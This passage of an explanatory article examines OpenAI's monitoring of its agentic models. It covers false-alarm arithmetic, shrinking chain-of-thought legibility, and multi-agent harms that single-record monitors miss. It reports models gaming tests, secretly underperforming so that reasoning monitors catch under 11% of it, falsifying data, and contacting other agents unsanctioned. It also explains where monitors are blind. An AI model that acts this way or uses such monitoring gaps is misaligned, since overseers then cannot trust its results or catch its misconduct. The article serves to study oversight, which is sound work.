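Stopping a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has done. If an agent acts every three seconds and the monitor needs 30 seconds to flag a bad action, the agent takes about ten more actions before the alert. In the seal order, a late alert could still prevent a second purchase or keep a subagent from opening more mail, but it couldn't recall an email already sent to Birch. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

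A business can have alerts sent to its own server. An alert about an API project arrives as an ID, which the firm's software uses to look up the category of concern and the affected request. The explanation only describes the category, and it may be missing. The alert can also show that OpenAI has registered a block, but this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. Someone at the pump firm would have to check the purchasing system to find out.

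### From employees' coding agents to all of Astra's tool use

At first, OpenAI used models to look for problems in completed work. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) described how reasoning models could find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users responded to ChatGPT. A response such as "I never asked you to change that" is a useful hint, but users can only point out problems they notice. OpenAI's early monitoring also covered its employees' use of Codex and many training runs for its leading models.

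By July, it was clear that testing models before release was not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited group inside the company. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The Hugging Face attack happened in the same month.

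With Astra, OpenAI extended internal monitoring to all work in which the model uses tools, including training and evaluations. Since the September launch, it has run a similar system for customers in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, which it says takes significant computing power. The help page describes this as a system for Astra models, so a firm that moves its agents to the cheaper Sol may not keep the same protection.

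Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four automated layers, starting with probes that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it produces text. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and then people respond.

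OpenAI has also started to publish more of what it finds. In September, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to report. In November, the company introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page lists as a way "to track and stop AI workloads".

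### Why most alerts can be wrong

A monitor can miss bad behaviour or raise a false alarm, and a useful score has to take both mistakes into account. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. OpenAI combines them in a score called g-mean², which it uses with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. The name refers to the square of the geometric mean. Since the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, the score is

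g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, although it would be right 99.9% of the time if only one action in 1,000 were bad. A monitor that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

A high score can still mean that most alerts are wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are right. If *b* is the share of actions that are bad, the general formula for the share of correct alerts is

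TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *b*)).

This monitor scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. If one action in ten were bad instead of one in 1,000, 91% of its alerts would be correct. A second monitor that caught 99% of bad actions and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would also score 0.89. But with one bad action in 1,000, it would catch only nine more bad actions than the first monitor in every 100,000 actions, while raising 9,990 false alarms, and only 1% of its alerts would be correct. A company therefore needs to know both rates, and roughly how common bad behaviour is in its own work, before it can plan how many people should read the alerts.

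False alarms are also a problem in practice. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the alerts were right. That is much better than 8%, but a reviewer would still spend most of their time on false alarms. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect, with 71% to 81% of cases caught, and all of those cases were artificial.

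Several layers of checks can reduce false alarms. If a second check on the 1,089 alerts in the example kept 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones, people would receive 81 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. About 62% of the alerts would then be right, but the system would catch 81% of bad actions instead of 90%. These figures assume the two checks make independent mistakes.

A false alarm can stop a user's legitimate work, and OpenAI warned before the launch that this could happen to long-running agents. If a monitor judged each action separately and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt 63% of harmless tasks with 100 actions. To interrupt only 1% of such tasks, it could flag only about one harmless action in 10,000. Reading the whole task can help a monitor avoid false alarms, because an earlier instruction may explain a step that looks suspicious.

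### Less reasoning to read

In OpenAI's tests, a monitor running on GPT-5.6 Sol answers a question about what another model has done. In some tests, the researchers change the other model's situation, for example by giving it a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced that model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or judge whether the model's finished work has a certain property, such as showing that it cheated on a coding task.

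Astra's chain of thought revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence the monitor needs. Sometimes Astra writes almost nothing. The gap is especially large at medium effort, where Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's. It mostly closed when both models wrote more, but remained in two groups of tests. In those, the researchers' change influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change.

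A monitor that read only the model's actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, since Astra more often acknowledged what had influenced its final answers in two groups of tests. But in another test, Astra scored better only because it hid a forbidden action less skilfully, and some of the remaining difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

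Astra's written reasoning is probably shorter partly because it needs less of it. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra did so on problems that would take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When a model can work out more without writing it down, a monitor has less to read, even if the model isn't concealing anything.

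The institute could generally understand the reasoning that Astra did write, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. Outsiders usually get only a summary of the reasoning. In the institute's long simulated security tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. If this also happens in ordinary use, a customer who wants to monitor agents independently will have to rely mostly on what the agents do.

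Astra can also control its reasoning much better than earlier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how OpenAI began to report this ability in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Models almost always failed at it then, which OpenAI considered a good sign, since a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't hide much in it. The tests give models harmless instructions, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra, six months after that first report, 60.9%.

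OpenAI doesn't know why Astra is so much better at this. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning. Grading the reasoning would be risky, because a model that is penalised for writing about cheating might learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, its success depended on what it was trying to conceal. In one test, Sol and Astra had to get questions wrong on purpose. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. This matters because companies use test results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

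Monitors caught conspicuous actions more easily. When OpenAI told Astra to attack planted targets during a security exercise, a full-context monitor caught every successful attack. In a sabotage test, a similar monitor designed for that setting caught almost everything, but OpenAI's regular system sometimes rated the problem too low to page the security team. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task. The greatest danger is therefore misbehaviour that looks like ordinary work and takes little reasoning.

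### When each record looks harmless

Monitoring may miss harm that several agents cause together, even if each agent's reasoning is perfectly readable. Suppose five of the pump firm's agents each detect that seals are running low and order 400. Every order matches the stock record and every agent's reasoning is honest, but the firm has bought 2,000 seals. A monitor that reads one record at a time would find nothing to flag.

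Data can leak in the same way. One agent saves customers' discounts in a shared folder for the sales team, as instructed. An employee asks another agent to send Birch the drawings in that folder, and it sends everything in the folder. The first agent shared nothing outside the firm, and the second may not have checked what else was in the folder. A monitor would have to connect the two agents' records to find the cause.

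Connecting records takes much more work as the number of agents grows. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how much text the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to process. The agents left about 1.2 million file fragments on their message board, and some records of their work ran to millions of tokens. By their last visit, the investigators were allowed to process 400 million tokens a minute with OpenAI's models. Matching that rate would take more than a million people, each reading 250 words a minute.

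Simple software can catch some group effects with less computation than a model that reads the agents' reasoning. The pump firm could add up each day's orders for the same part and hold any that exceed a limit, which would stop the extra seals. This only works for harms that someone has anticipated.

A larger group can also be easier to catch. If ten agents join in the same misconduct and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each one, it will detect at least one 97% of the time. The alert is only useful if someone also checks the other agents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had seen an alert about agents' improvised messages and let the run continue.

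OpenAI has begun to measure unwanted contact between agents. In security exercises similar to the ones involved in the attack, 43% of GPT-5.6 Sol's records included speculation about other agents and about contacting them. For Astra, the figure was under 4%, and it arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of cases. The first two figures come from the models' reasoning, so Astra's could be lower partly because it writes less. The tests also don't measure how often agents working for the same user in Codex contact each other, which is the situation closest to ordinary work with subagents. OpenAI noticed such contact in its internal testing.

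OpenAI also can't see everything that happens in a customer's tools. If an Astra agent calls the pump firm's `create_order` function and receives the answer "order placed", OpenAI's monitor can read the call and the answer, but it can't see that a fault in the firm's software sent the order twice. If the firm also uses another company's models for some of its agents, OpenAI has no record of their work unless it appears in messages or tool results that Astra receives.

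Only the pump firm can reconstruct everything that happened, and OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history. The firm should give each job a single number and attach it to every agent's tool calls, all approvals and all entries in the purchasing system. The firm could then find every action connected with an alert, including those of agents that OpenAI's monitor never flagged.

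### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline mainly because Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests. OpenAI considers good behaviour the most important protection and monitoring an additional one. It also points out that the worst results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to avoid detection, and that highly destructive actions are usually visible without reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the monitor.

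Some of the evidence of Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning, which weakens this argument. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, the monitor raised fewer than half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. The two models could be equally prone to serious misbehaviour only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's. That would be a large drop for a monitor that also reads actions, so Astra probably does behave better, but the improvement could be smaller than the flags suggest.

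Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute, also an outside evaluator, found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so.

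*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a critical essay from July, approved of the pause after the long-running model's failures but objected to fixing such problems one at a time. It argued that learning from failures can work if OpenAI finds the underlying cause, but that if OpenAI only patches each new symptom, it is "sitting on a time bomb". The essay appeared before Astra's release, but its objection is more serious for a model with less readable reasoning. If training mainly removes the misbehaviour that monitors detect, what remains will mostly be misbehaviour they miss.

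OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods, which are monitoring, fixed tests, and audits that try to make a model misbehave, and says each falls short in some way. The company is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text, and training a model to confess what it has done. These could help with a model that writes little, though OpenAI says it is uncertain whether they will be enough as models become more capable.

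monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their claims about monitoring. They would check whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last question matters because companies often build monitors from their own models, which may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

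Such evaluators could also check a promise OpenAI made when it released Astra. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for the limit.
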